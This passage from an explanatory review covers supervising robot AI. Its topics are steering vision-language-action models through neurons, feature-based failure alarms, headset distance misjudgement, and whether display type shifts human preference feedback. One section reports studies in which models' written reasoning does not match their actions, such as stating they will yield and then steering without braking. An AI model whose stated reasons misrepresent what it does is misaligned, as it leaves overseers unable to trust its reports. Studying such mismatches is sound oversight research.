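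In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons with a recognisable meaning. Part of each layer computes a weighted sum *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + …, where each *w* is a fixed vector belonging to one neuron and each *a* is that neuron's current activation. Comparing a vector with the model's vocabulary shows which words it makes more likely. The researchers chose groups of neurons linked to words such as "slow" or "up" and fixed their activations at a chosen value while the robot was working, without retraining the model.

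In simulation, the "fast" neurons made OpenVLA's arm move 28 per cent farther on average than the "slow" ones. On a real arm running another VLA, π0-FAST, the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and the "slow" neurons produced commands for the slowest movements. The "high" and "fast" neurons changed little compared with no intervention. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered commands while the software recorded what the steered model would have done, so the test doesn't show that a supervisor could safely slow a working robot this way. Häon and colleagues also warn that one group of neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

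A model can represent a concept internally without acting on it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five VLAs and found that a simple classifier could identify from a model's activations what kind of instruction it had received, with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet the models often ignored the instruction when the scene alone suggested a task. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts on one set of tasks, but in only 12 per cent on a set where the scene left the goal unclear. When the researchers told another model, π0.5, *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts. A display that read "empty cup" from the network's activations could therefore be accurate while the robot's arm reached for the full one. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) states that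 earlier work had not systematically studied how and where VLAs process changes in wording internally.

Grant and colleagues also recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them into the model while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. The arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated episodes. In tests on a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after the recording. In all 50 trials, the gripper went to the object's old position and closed on air or on whatever else was there. They conclude that the model stores movements as paths to fixed coordinates, which would explain why VLAs often fail when an object is a few centimetres from its usual place.

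The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because the inserted activations replaced those in the last two of the 18 layers that generate π0.5's actions, leaving little later computation in which the camera image could correct the path. Without the insertion, the real arm went to the object's new position. The effect was also much weaker in two of the other models, at 52 and 57 per cent.

### Turning internal features into an alarm

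A supervisor can't watch thousands of activations, so *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to convert them into a warning with a short explanation. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. The software names a feature only if a fact, such as "the gripper is near the bowl", is true almost every time the feature is active, and the match still holds in new episodes. An alarm compares the activity of the named features with their activity in successful attempts.

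When a gripper closes short of a bowl, a person watching can't tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while the one for "gripper near bowl" is not, the system reports a decision to close early. On π0.5, a failure alarm based on these features had an AUROC of 0.991, meaning that a randomly chosen failing attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one 99.1 per cent of the time. An alarm based on the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.988 but raised twice as many false alarms.

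The explanation lists the features that contributed most to the alarm. Their contributions can be calculated exactly because the alarm score is a weighted sum, but they explain why the alarm went off, which may not be why the robot failed. As with the outlines, somebody has to check separately whether the features affect the policy. Ahmed and colleagues do this for some features by forcing them to stay active. In OpenVLA, this made the arm move in the named way in at least 92 per cent of steps for 12 of 14 motion concepts. Grant and colleagues, however, found many cases in which switching off a single feature had no effect, probably because several features carry the same information. A feature that can move the arm is therefore not necessarily the reason the arm moved on a particular occasion.

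Researchers also disagree about how general such features are. According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier study by Swann and colleagues found that most features responded only to a narrow set of scenes and at most one in ten was general. Ahmed's group attributes this to the study's method, which averaged the activations for all parts of the image, instruction and action before extracting features. Results from Grant and colleagues give this explanation some support. When they passed π0.5's activations through an autoencoder that averaged over the parts of the coming action, the robot's success rate fell to 3 per cent, compared with 81 per cent when the autoencoder kept the parts separate.

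### Whether a robot's stated reasons match its actions

Some VLAs write a short plan or justification, often called a chain of thought, before they act. This text is much easier to read than activations or gradients, but it may not match what the robot does. The table-clearing robot might reassure the supervisor by writing "Now I need to pick up the empty cup" and then reach for the full one.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, describe this kind of failure in a simulated arm that planned to pick up a can of soup but grasped the cream cheese. On tasks like those in its training data, the model's written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the actions. The researchers added a check in which the model proposes ten action sequences, a simulator predicts where each one leads, and a separate vision-language model compares the predicted final image with the written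 plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. This raised success rates by up to 15 per cent on new combinations of familiar tasks. The predictions came from copies of the simulated world, so they were far more accurate than a real robot could obtain. The checking model can also misjudge fine contact between a gripper and an object.

A robot's stated reasons can match its actions without having caused them. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at its action. They studied driving models that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it, and then output a path for the car. They used Google's AI model Gemini to check five links in this chain, such as whether the description matched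 the camera image and whether the path matched the justification. The table shows results for about 20,000 driving scenes in Germany.

| How the model was trained | All five links consistent | Description fits the scene | Path fits the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| On recorded driving with written reasoning | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Also rewarded for accurate paths | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
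| Also rewarded for accurate paths and consistent reasoning | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Even the best model's path did not fit its justification in more than a quarter of scenes. The improvement may also be somewhat overstated, because Gemini's judgements both trained the system that gave the consistency reward and scored the final results. Adding the consistency reward made the paths about 4 per cent less accurate than rewarding accuracy alone.

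The researchers then used image editing to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. In one scene, a model wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. Alpamayo-1.5, an openly available driving model, wrote that it would yield to the cyclist but steered without braking. The model trained for consistency both recognised the hazard and responded for the stated reason in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes versus three, which Foutter and colleagues describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, so the low scores may partly reflect the unfamiliar images.

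A supervisor can still treat a mismatch between words and movement as a sign of trouble without knowing how the network works. Agreement is weaker evidence because, as Foutter and colleagues explain, a model can compute its action without using the text and produce a fitting justification alongside it. To find out whether the text controls the action, a researcher has to change the text and see whether the action changes. If somebody replaces "keep to the lane" with "turn right" and the car still goes straight, the text wasn't controlling the car. The same test matters for any interface that lets a supervisor correct a robot by editing its written plan, because changing "full cup" to "empty cup" helps only if the text controls the arm.

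## How well people judge distance through headsets and cameras

An outline round the full cup shows the supervisor which object the robot is responding to, but not how far the gripper still has to go. To stop the arm in time, the supervisor must judge that distance, often through a headset or a camera image. Since the 1990s, researchers have repeatedly found that people wearing VR headsets judge objects to be nearer than they are. *Five canonical findings from 30 years of psychological experimentation in virtual reality* (Bailenson, DeVeaux and colleagues, 2025) counts this among the field's most dependable results.

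Most of the experiments measure egocentric distance, from the viewer to an object. A supervisor often needs an exocentric distance instead, such as the gap between a gripper and a cup, and the evidence on how well people judge these distances is mixed. *The Impact of Navigation on Proxemics in an Immersive Virtual Environment* (2025) cites one comparison with real life in which people in VR underestimated distances extending away from them but not distances running across their view.

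### Walking to a target with closed eyes

When people estimate a distance in metres, their answer depends on their idea of a metre as well as on how far away the target looks. Blind walking avoids this problem. A participant looks at a target on the floor for about five seconds, closes their eyes so they can't correct themselves on the way, and walks to where they think the target was. The experimenter removes the target before the walk and measures how far the person walked. According to *Methods for measuring egocentric distance perception in visual modality*, the method's inventor tried eye masks but found that people couldn't walk naturally in them.

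Blind walking is useful for testing headsets because people do it well without one. *Distance Estimation in Virtual Reality* cites studies that found no systematic error up to 20 or 25 metres, and others that found a small but consistent shortfall. Researchers still disagree about what the walks reveal. In *Perceiving distance in virtual reality*, Creem-Regehr, Stefanucci and Bodenheimer (2023) describe one view that people see real distances as too short and walking corrects the error, and another that people see the distances correctly and only the units in their verbal estimates are off. Practice before the experiment also affects the results, and *VR Distance Judgments are Affected by the Amount of Pre-Experiment Blind Walking* (2022) notes that few studies give details of it.

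*Distance Perception in the Oculus Quest and Oculus Quest 2* compared walking with verbal report in a real classroom and in a virtual copy of it. Each of the 93 participants saw only one version and judged targets 1 to 5 metres away. The table gives their average judgements as a percentage of the true distance.

| | Real classroom | Quest | Quest 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance walked | 88% | 68% | 70% |
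| Distance reported | 94% | 82% | 75% |

Even in real surroundings, people usually underestimate distances when they state them aloud, but they walk close to the correct distance. In this classroom, however, walks fell further short than verbal estimates. A headset's score therefore means little without a real-world comparison using the same method. People walked 77 per cent as far with the Quest as in the classroom, and 80 per cent as far with the Quest 2. Verbal estimates were 87 per cent of the classroom estimates with the Quest and 80 per cent with the Quest 2.

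Maruhn, Schneider and Bengler (2019), in *Measuring egocentric distance perception in virtual reality*, compared six methods of measuring judged distance on the same 30 people in a virtual city and found that the results differed significantly. For objects within arm's reach, researchers can use blind reaching, in which the picture disappears as the person starts to reach. Westermeier, Murmu and colleagues (2025), in *Interpupillary to Inter-Camera Distance of Video See-Through AR*, tested 72 people this way with a Quest 3 headset. Each extra millimetre of real distance added about 0.97 millimetres to the judged distance, so judged distances were compressed far less than in the walking experiment. A supervisor leaning over a virtual copy of the table may therefore judge the distance to a nearby cup fairly well but misjudge the distance to a robot across the room.

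### Older headsets, newer headsets and camera passthrough

Creem-Regehr and colleagues report that judged distances averaged 74 per cent of the intended distance in studies published between 1993 and 2012. (They say this figure comes from a review of 78 articles, but the Quest paper cites the same review for a figure of 73 per cent from 33 studies.) For the newest headsets, they give an average of about 82 per cent, taken from a meta-analysis by Kelly (2023), *Distance Perception in Virtual Reality*. At these averages, a target 5 metres away would have seemed 3.7 metres away in the older studies and 4.1 metres away with the newest headsets.

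Results vary widely around the average. The Quest paper lists results from 66 to 102 per cent for the HTC Vive and from 75 to 104 per cent for the Oculus Rift, two headsets released in 2016. The later Quest models scored near the bottom of those ranges. Employers therefore can't infer the error from a headset's age or correct for it by multiplying every distance by the same factor. In *On the strengths and weaknesses of virtual reality in distance estimation*, Kurpinar, Doğan and colleagues (2025) conclude from studies published between 2014 and 2024 that VR cannot yet replace real surroundings for judging distance in architecture and engineering.

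Passthrough headsets show the real room through front-mounted cameras. Santoso and Bailenson (2024), in *How Video Passthrough Headsets Influence Perception of Self and Others*, had 40 people walk blind to a target 3.12 metres away, with and without a Quest 3. With the headset on, they stopped about 9 centimetres further short of the target than in separate trials without it, and 21 centimetres further short than just after taking it off. These differences are 3 to 7 per cent of the distance, much smaller than the loss in the virtual classroom. But after four minutes in the headset, participants averaged 26.9 on a sickness questionnaire, compared with 9.4 without it. Scores above 20 count as bad, so this is a poor sign for anyone who has to wear such a headset through a shift.

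The error was also small in the reaching experiment by Westermeier and colleagues, where people using passthrough reached about 7.5 millimetres less far than people in VR. Both groups gave similar ratings for workload and sense of presence, so a designer could not have detected the difference from the questionnaires. A few millimetres matter little when an operator is choosing between two cups, but could matter when guiding a gripper round a thin handle.

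People misjudge distance differently on an ordinary screen than in a headset. In *Examining the Results of Virtual Reality-Based Egocentric Distance Estimation Tests*, people using a desktop display tended to judge distances correctly or overestimate them, especially at 130 and 160 centimetres. With a Gear VR headset, they usually underestimated distances between 40 and 130 centimetres but often overestimated at 25 centimetres. They also answered 36 to 57 per cent faster with the headset. A supervisor who switches from a monitor to a headset may therefore go from overestimating distances to underestimating them.

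### Why distances look too short

Researchers have proposed many causes, and Creem-Regehr and colleagues conclude that none fully explains the error. One possible cause is a narrow field of view. Stanford University (2024) estimates that people in a passthrough headset see around half of what they normally would, which hides much of the floor near their feet. Masnadi and colleagues tested this cause by changing the visible area within a single headset, keeping its weight and screen the same. People judged distances more accurately with a wider view, but a taller view made no clear difference. Restricting people's view of the real world has little effect on their judgements, so a narrow view can't be the only cause.

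Weight is another candidate. Kurpinar and colleagues found it to be the significant factor in their meta-analysis. It may work through eye height. A viewer can work out the distance to a point on the floor from

*d* = *h* cot *θ*

where *h* is the height of the eyes and *θ* is the angle by which the line of sight dips below the horizon. Research in real surroundings suggests that people overestimate this angle by a factor of about 1.5. For someone with eyes 1.6 metres above the floor, a target 5 metres away lies 17.7 degrees below the horizon. If it feels like 26.6 degrees, the formula gives only 3.2 metres. A heavy headset that pulls the head forward might add to the error. However, when experimenters tilted a whole virtual world by 5.7 degrees, people walked the same distances as before. The Quest, Vive and Rift also weigh between 470 and 571 grams, which seems too narrow a range to explain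 their very different scores.

Better image quality has improved distance judgments less than one might expect. In an experiment that Creem-Regehr and colleagues describe, people underestimated distances by about half at every level of graphics quality. The Quest and Quest 2 gave similar results, although the Quest 2 has a sharper screen. Specific details such as shadows can still help because they show where an object touches the ground, but the objects in the virtual classroom cast none. Sharpness also matters for tasks other than judging distance. *The Perceptual Cost of Passthrough* (2026) is about how passthrough headsets degrade fine detail, contrast and colour, all of which a supervisor needs to tell whether a cup is full.

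In real surroundings, people's eyes turn inwards towards a near object (vergence) and their lenses focus on it (accommodation). Most headsets fix the focus at one depth, so vergence and accommodation no longer match. Bailenson and colleagues regard solving this conflict as vital. But according to Creem-Regehr and colleagues, people get little distance information from either signal beyond 2 or 3 metres, so the conflict is unlikely to explain errors at 10 metres by itself.

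*Measuring eye vergence angle in extended reality* casts further doubt on it. Participants reported virtual objects as 27 per cent nearer in VR, and 15 per cent nearer in AR, than real objects at the same depth, even though their eyes turned almost exactly as they would for the correct distance. The error must therefore arise after the eyes have found the object, or from some other cue.

In *Auditory and Visual Virtualization in 6DoF XR* (2026), people judged the distance to sound sources less accurately in a virtual copy of a laboratory, but with no significant bias towards near or far. When the sound was virtual, they judged its source to be too near.

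### How much depth two eyes can detect

The two eyes see a scene from slightly different positions, and the resulting difference between their images is called binocular disparity. Suppose the eyes are a distance *e* apart. Their lines of sight to a point straight ahead at distance *Z* meet at an angle of about *e*/*Z* radians. For a point that is Δ*Z* farther away, the angle is *e*/(*Z* + Δ*Z*). The disparity between the points is the difference between these angles:

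*δ* = *e*/*Z* − *e*/(*Z* + Δ*Z*) ≈ *e*Δ*Z*/*Z*²

The approximation holds when Δ*Z* is small compared with *Z*.

If a viewer's eyes are 63 millimetres apart and two cups are 2 metres and 2.05 metres away, the disparity between the cups is 0.063 × 0.05 / 2² ≈ 0.00079 radians, or about 2.7 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). On a headset with 25 pixels per degree, each pixel covers 2.4 arcminutes, so the difference in depth shifts the image by roughly one pixel. The same 5-centimetre gap would produce a shift of about four and a half pixels at 1 metre and about a quarter of a pixel at 4 metres. Software can convey shifts smaller than a pixel by blending colours at an object's edge, but blur or video compression can easily remove them.

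Halving the distance quadruples the disparity, so moving the viewpoint closer is very effective. Looking from the side may be better still. From the side at 2 metres, the 5 centimetres run across the picture and span about 86 arcminutes, or 36 pixels. This explains much of the value of the side-on view computed by the early telerobotics program that the National Research Council describes.

### Seeing through a robot's cameras

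A robot's cameras can be closer together or farther apart than human eyes. Cameras a distance *c* apart record a disparity of *c*Δ*Z*/*Z*² between two objects at distance *Z* that are separated in depth by Δ*Z*. If a headset shows each eye one camera's picture at the correct viewing angle, the scene appears scaled by *e*/*c*, where *e* is the distance between the viewer's eyes. With cameras 126 millimetres apart, twice the spacing of the viewer's eyes, an object 2 metres away should appear to be 1 metre away. But the disparity between two cups at 2 metres, one 5 centimetres behind the other, also doubles, to about 5.4 arcminutes, so it is easier to see which cup is nearer.

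Cameras mounted close together on a robot's wrist have the opposite effect. If they are half as far apart as human eyes, a cup 30 centimetres away should look 60 centimetres away. The supervisor would then think the gripper had twice as far to go and might stop it too late. The distortion is probably smaller for familiar objects like cups, because people know roughly how large they are.

Errors in the assumed spacing between a viewer's eyes can affect distance judgements much less than geometry predicts. Westermeier and colleagues cite a calculation for a stereo screen 80 centimetres from the viewer, in which an error of 1 millimetre moves an object from 10.4 to 12.8 metres. Yet a VR study they describe found no significant relation between such mismatches and people's judgements at medium range. Their own experiment with the Quest 3 did find an effect within arm's reach. The headset's lenses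 adjust to the wearer's eyes, but its cameras have a fixed spacing. For each extra millimetre between a person's eyes, reaches shifted outwards by about 2.4 millimetres in passthrough relative to VR.

Camera height affects perceived distance through the formula *d* = *h* cot *θ*. Suppose a low robot's camera is 0.4 metres above the floor and an object lies 2 metres ahead, so that cot *θ* = 5. A viewer who unconsciously applies their own eye height of 1.6 metres would place the object 8 metres away. The error should be smaller when other cues are present. In one set of VR experiments, lowering the viewpoint by 50 centimetres made people walk farther, but only when they felt that their virtual body was their own. Raising the viewpoint had no effect. *A Waist-Mounted Interface for Mobile Viewpoint-Height Transformation Affecting Spatial Perception* reports that seeing through real waist-height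 cameras in a headset changed how people perceived the space they were walking through. A correctly aligned grid of one-metre squares drawn on the floor would give a robot operator a scale that doesn't depend on eye height.

### Learning to judge better

People can recalibrate by walking around a virtual room with their eyes open. They learn how fast the scene should move past them, and their later blind walks become more accurate. According to the Quest paper, ordinary exploration works as well as a controlled training procedure. Seeing the real room before its virtual copy also helps.

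This improvement might occur because people see the space differently, because they change how far they walk for a given perceived distance, or because they deliberately apply a correction such as "add a bit". To separate these explanations, Kelly and colleagues tested whether walking practice also improved judgements of an object's size, which few people would know how to correct deliberately. Practice did improve size judgements, but less than it improved blind walking. It therefore seems to change perception itself, along with something specific to walking.

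Creem-Regehr and colleagues report that walking to objects 1 to 2 metres away improved distance judgements in that range but not at 4 to 5 metres. In another study they describe, practice between 1 and 5 metres carried over to targets 7 to 11 metres away, and similar effects carried over to a different virtual environment. Practice at reaching did not improve blind walking or size judgements at longer range. Training by touching virtual cups is therefore unlikely to help someone judge how far a mobile robot is from a wall.

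Westermeier and colleagues gave participants 30 practice reaches and let them see and correct their error after each one. The average signed error did not change significantly after practice, although 31 people said they had improved. They may have been right, because reaches that are too long cancel out reaches that are too short in a signed average. Confirming that they improved would require measuring the size of each error, regardless of direction.

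Most remote supervisors sit still, so they get none of the feedback that comes from walking. An interface could occasionally ask them to estimate a distance and then show the measured value. In blind-walking tests, people adjust how far they walk when told how accurate they were, but the correction doesn't necessarily transfer to other kinds of response. Training should therefore use the response the job requires, such as pressing stop when the gripper is 10 centimetres from an obstacle.

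Recalibration can also cause errors after the headset comes off. When experimenters made a virtual scene move past people faster or slower than they were walking, the participants later walked different distances in the real world. In the passthrough experiment, people walked about 12 centimetres farther just after removing the headset than in the separate trials without it, but Santoso and Bailenson report no significant after-effect. Participants wore the headset for only four minutes, so this result may not apply to a technician who supervises a robot through one for hours and then steps into its workspace.

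### Distance, order, clearance and time to collision

A headset that makes everything look 25 per cent nearer affects some judgements more than others. The table applies this error to four judgements a supervisor might make.

| Judgement | True situation | How it looks | Who took part in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute distance | A cup is 1 m away | 75 cm away | People who walked, reached or gave a number |
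| Order | Cups are 1 m and 1.1 m away | Same order, but 7.5 cm apart instead of 10 cm | Headset users comparing distances |
| Clearance | A robot 50 cm wide approaches a 60 cm gap | 37.5 cm and 45 cm, so it still fits | Walkers, and novices watching Baxter |
| Time to collision | A gripper is 60 cm from a cup and moving at 30 cm/s | 45 cm at 22.5 cm/s, still 2 seconds | Not measured by blind walking or reaching |

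A uniform error in perceived distance doesn't change which of two objects looks nearer, but noise can reverse their order more easily when the apparent difference is smaller. The Quest paper mentions a separate study by Arora and colleagues of relative distance in the original Quest. Comparing two objects in a headset is similar to a supervisor's task, except that the supervisor also has to watch a moving robot.

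When a display makes widths look smaller than they are, people can reliably judge whether a robot will fit through a gap only if both appear in the same picture. A supervisor who remembers that the robot is 50 centimetres wide, but sees a gap that looks 45 centimetres wide, would wrongly stop it. Drawing the robot's width on the floor, as the phone app's buffer zone does, lets people compare it with the gap because both appear to shrink together.

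In *Obstacle Circumvention Strategies During Omnidirectional Treadmill Walking in Virtual Reality*, people on a treadmill passed virtual obstacles with 18 to 19 centimetres more clearance than in the real world. The researchers suggest that misjudged distance may be part of the reason, but people also walked more slowly and had to get used to the treadmill. They were also protecting their own bodies, unlike a remote supervisor. Robot drivers fall between walkers and supervisors, because they learn at once that they misjudged a gap when the robot hits a wall. How much room people like a robot to leave them depends more on comfort than on perception.

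The Baxter experiment is closer to supervision because participants judged a plan they hadn't made. But Rosen and colleagues didn't measure perceived distance separately, so some of the participants' mistakes may have come from haste or a flawed overlay rather than from misjudged distance.

In the two seconds before the gripper reaches the full cup, the supervisor most needs to judge the time to collision. This equals the remaining distance divided by the closing speed, so a supervisor who underestimates both by the same proportion still gets the time right. If they judged the speed correctly but saw the distance as 45 centimetres, they would expect contact after 1.5 seconds and stop early. The narrow wrist cameras would make the same distance look like 1.2 metres, so a supervisor who judged the speed correctly would expect contact after 4 seconds and stop too late. Blind walking tests can't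 show which of these happens, because their targets don't move.

The robot can often measure the gap itself and display it as a number, much like the virtual tape measures of the early 1990s. The supervisor then doesn't have to judge the distance, but the number depends on the robot's sensors. If its depth camera sees through a glass in front of the cup, the display may show 20 centimetres of free space when the gripper is about to hit the glass.

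## Rating the same robot behaviour in virtual reality and on a screen

A person who perceives a robot passing 1.2 metres away as only 1 metre away may want it to keep a greater distance in future. Such reactions can affect the robot's later behaviour, because developers can use people's ratings to train its next policy. In preference-based learning, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people watch two recordings of a robot and say which they prefer. Software learns to predict their choices and then rewards the robot for behaviour they would probably choose.

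In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) tested whether the display affects people's choices. They asked 31 people to compare the same pairs of robot paths in a VR headset and in two kinds of video.

### The same 25 pairs in three displays

The robot was a simulated wheeled machine that drove around boxes to a goal while a simulated person stood nearby. For each pair of routes, two policies trained to behave differently drove from the same start to the same goal. The researchers discarded routes with collisions or loops, so participants usually had to choose between two acceptable routes.

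The 31 participants each judged 25 pairs in all three displays, giving 2,325 answers. In VR, they stood where the simulated person stood. The first-person video showed the robot from the same spot, with the camera turning to follow it. The top-down video showed the whole route from above, with a wooden mannequin in place of the person. The order of the displays and the order of the pairs within each display were random.

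Participants watched the two routes one after the other. They could not replay the routes or answer that both were equally good, so anyone who had forgotten the first route or saw no difference had to guess.

About 81 per cent of participants ranked VR first for usefulness, and 91 per cent ranked it first as the display they intended to use. (These percentages match 26 and 29 people out of 32, although the researchers say they excluded one of their 32 participants after technical problems.) Participants also felt more confident in their evaluations and had more fun with VR than with either video. No display stood out for ease of use.

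Their answers often changed from one display to another:

| Displays compared | Same answer, on average | Standard deviation between participants |
|---|---|---|
| VR and top-down video | 69.2% | 9.6 points |
| VR and first-person video | 68.6% | 11.8 points |
| Top-down and first-person video | 67.0% | 14.2 points |

De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change between displays, and advise researchers to use the same display throughout data collection.

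### How much of the disagreement is ordinary inconsistency

People don't always answer the same question the same way on separate occasions, even when they see the same thing, and how consistently they do so is called test-retest reliability. Participants in this study never saw a pair twice in the same display, so the results can't separate the effect of changing the display from ordinary inconsistency.

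Ordinary inconsistency could account for all of the disagreement. Suppose a participant has one stable preference for each pair, and each answer independently matches it with probability *p*, whatever the display. Two answers agree if both match the preference or both miss it, so the expected agreement is

*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

With *p* = 0.81, the expected agreement is 0.81² + 0.19² ≈ 0.69, which is what the researchers observed. Someone who made a mistake on about one answer in five would produce the same agreement even if the display had no effect.

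A different pattern of inconsistency fits equally well. If a participant always gave the same answer to 38 per cent of the pairs and guessed on the rest, agreement would be 0.38 + 0.62/2 = 0.69. Frequent guessing is plausible when people must choose between two similar routes they have seen only once.

People's answers from the two videos agreed with each other slightly less often than either agreed with their answers from VR. If VR gave people a different impression of the robot from video, the two videos should have produced the closest agreement. Answers differed between the two videos for 33.0 per cent of pairs, between VR and the top-down video for 30.8 per cent, and between VR and the first-person video for 31.4 per cent. With only two possible answers, at least two of a person's three answers to a pair must match. The VR answer therefore differed from both video answers in (30.8 +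 31.4 − 33.0)/2 = 14.6 per cent of pairs. By the same calculation, the top-down answer differed from the other two in 16.2 per cent and the first-person answer in 16.8 per cent. The model with *p* = 0.81 predicts about 15.4 per cent for each.

People were more confident in VR, but their answers were not clearly more reliable. If *p* can differ between displays, the three agreement rates imply values of 0.82 for VR, 0.80 for top-down video and 0.79 for first-person video. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

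De Heuvel and colleagues also report considerable variation between participants. But each participant judged only 25 pairs, so chance would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points even if everyone were equally consistent. The standard deviation for VR and top-down video is hardly larger than that, but the 14.2 points for the two videos suggests that some people's judgements were more consistent between them than others'.

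### How often people repeat an answer

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) tested how often people repeat their judgements of a robot when the display stays the same. Forty-two people compared pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans, and each person saw ten of the pairs twice. With two plain videos side by side, people gave the same answer 79 per cent of the time. Another group used an interface that marked collisions and other key moments and charted how unusual each movement was. That group gave the same answer 89 per cent of the time, but took 39 per cent longer.

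The two groups didn't differ significantly in confidence, averaging 4.8 and 5.3 on a seven-point scale, so a designer who asked only about confidence could have missed the difference in consistency. The extra graphics may not explain all of that difference, because the enhanced interface also told people to take a break when they answered inconsistently.

Both repeat rates are higher than 69 per cent, which might suggest that changing the display does alter some preferences. Suppose people repeat an answer within one display with probability *r*, and a change of display reverses their real preference for a fraction *f* of pairs. Agreement between displays is then

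*A* = (1 − *f*)*r* + *f*(1 − *r*)

If *A* = 0.69, *f* is zero when *r* is 0.69, about 17 per cent when *r* is 0.79, and about 26 per cent when *r* is 0.89. But Lyu and colleagues let people replay the videos, and some of their recordings showed collisions, which give people an obvious reason to prefer one movement. Collision-free routes seen only once are probably harder to judge, so *r* could be well below 0.79.

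Other work has also found repeat rates near 69 per cent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 per cent. The rate was 74 per cent where they had originally found one response much better and 59 per cent where they had found it slightly better. Judgements of chatbot responses are a poor guide to judgements of robot paths, but asking people how strongly they prefer one option could help researchers identify unreliable answers for both.

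In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) asked ten people which actions they would want from a robot in 1,800 scenes. Each person answered 20 items twice without being told which ones were repeats. When the researchers score how well an AI model predicts people's choices, they give more weight to participants who answered the repeated items more consistently.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check what people's answers mean before deciding how to combine them. People may answer inconsistently because they have no preference, form one on the spot, or respond to how the question is presented. But repeating a question can't reveal every problem. A participant who always chose the most efficient route would look perfectly reliable, even if the researchers wanted to know which route felt most comfortable.

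To settle the question about displays, each participant could judge the same pairs twice in VR and twice on video, in random order. The average delay between two VR sessions should match the delay between a VR session and a video session, because people forget and change their criteria over time. One of Lyu's participants first thought that the robot must never knock a can over, then changed his priorities after seeing it pick up a fallen can. Based on the spread in the original study, 31 people would be enough to estimate each agreement rate with a standard error of about 2 or 3 percentage points. This would make it easy to detect a fall from 79 per cent agreement within a display to 69 per cent between displays.

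Even without this control, the advice to use one display throughout is sensible, because it takes little effort and avoids a possible source of inconsistency. The study gives good evidence that people like VR and feel surer of their answers in it, but much weaker evidence that VR changes which path they want.

### Which paths people chose when their answers differed

People whose answers differed between VR and video tended to choose shorter, more direct routes on video, while in VR they accepted more curved routes that kept the robot farther from the person. Headsets tend to make distances look shorter, which might explain part of this difference. A view from above also makes a detour easier to recognise.

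De Heuvel and colleagues report these differences without significance tests because they hadn't controlled how the two routes in each pair differed. The direction in which people's choices changed could be better evidence than how often they changed. If the changes were only random errors, people would choose the curved route in VR and the direct one on the screen about as often as the reverse. A consistent shift in one direction would suggest that the display affected their choices.

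Researchers could use the existing answers to test whether the average difference in path length between VR and top-down video arose by chance. The answers differ between the two displays on about 240 of the 775 pairs. Researchers could randomly swap the labels "VR" and "video" for each participant, recalculate the average difference, and repeat this thousands of times. If the swaps rarely produced a difference as large as the real one, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The uncontrolled routes wouldn't bias this comparison, because each participant saw the same pairs in both displays.

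### Training a robot on the answers

To turn preferences into behaviour, developers first train a reward model, a network that scores what the robot does at each moment of a path. If the scores add up to *R*ᴬ for one path and *R*ᴮ for the other, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers path A is

*P*(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*ᴬ − *R*ᴮ))

A path with a total score of 1.2 would have a 69 per cent chance of being chosen over one with a score of 0.4. If the person chose the lower-scoring path, training would adjust the network to raise that path's score relative to the other.

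De Heuvel and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the answers from each display. They then trained three navigation policies by trial and error, using the combined reward

*r* = 0.2 × preference reward + 0.8 × task reward

The task reward favours reaching the goal and penalises collisions, delays, loops and jerky movement. The preference reward lies between −1 and 1 and can contribute at most 0.2 per step, while a single event such as reaching the goal can contribute up to 16. But the preference reward applies at every step, so over the 49 steps of a typical trip it could add up to nearly 10, enough to influence the route.

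The table compares the resulting policies with a baseline trained without preferences. Each figure is an average over 1,000 simulated trips.

| Source of the preferences | Closest approach to the person | Trips with a collision | Path length | Total turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VR | 1.33 m | 5.8% | 4.9 m | 3.2 rad |
| Top-down video | 1.20 m | 5.8% | 4.9 m | 3.1 rad |
| First-person video | 1.28 m | 4.9% | 5.4 m | 4.1 rad |
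| None (baseline) | 1.25 m | 5.2% | 4.9 m | 2.8 rad |

The policy trained on VR answers kept 13 centimetres farther from the person than the one trained on top-down video, which fits the choices people made. The policy trained on first-person video took the longest and most winding routes, although people had chosen shorter and more direct routes in that video than in VR.

Randomness in training may explain some of these differences, because the study describes only one policy per display. Training several policies on the same VR answers would show how much they vary. If their average clearances differed by 10 centimetres, a 13-centimetre gap between displays would be weak evidence that the display mattered. All four policies still collided about once in every twenty trips, and their collision rates are too close to rank them, since with 1,000 trips each rate has a standard error of about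 0.7 percentage points.

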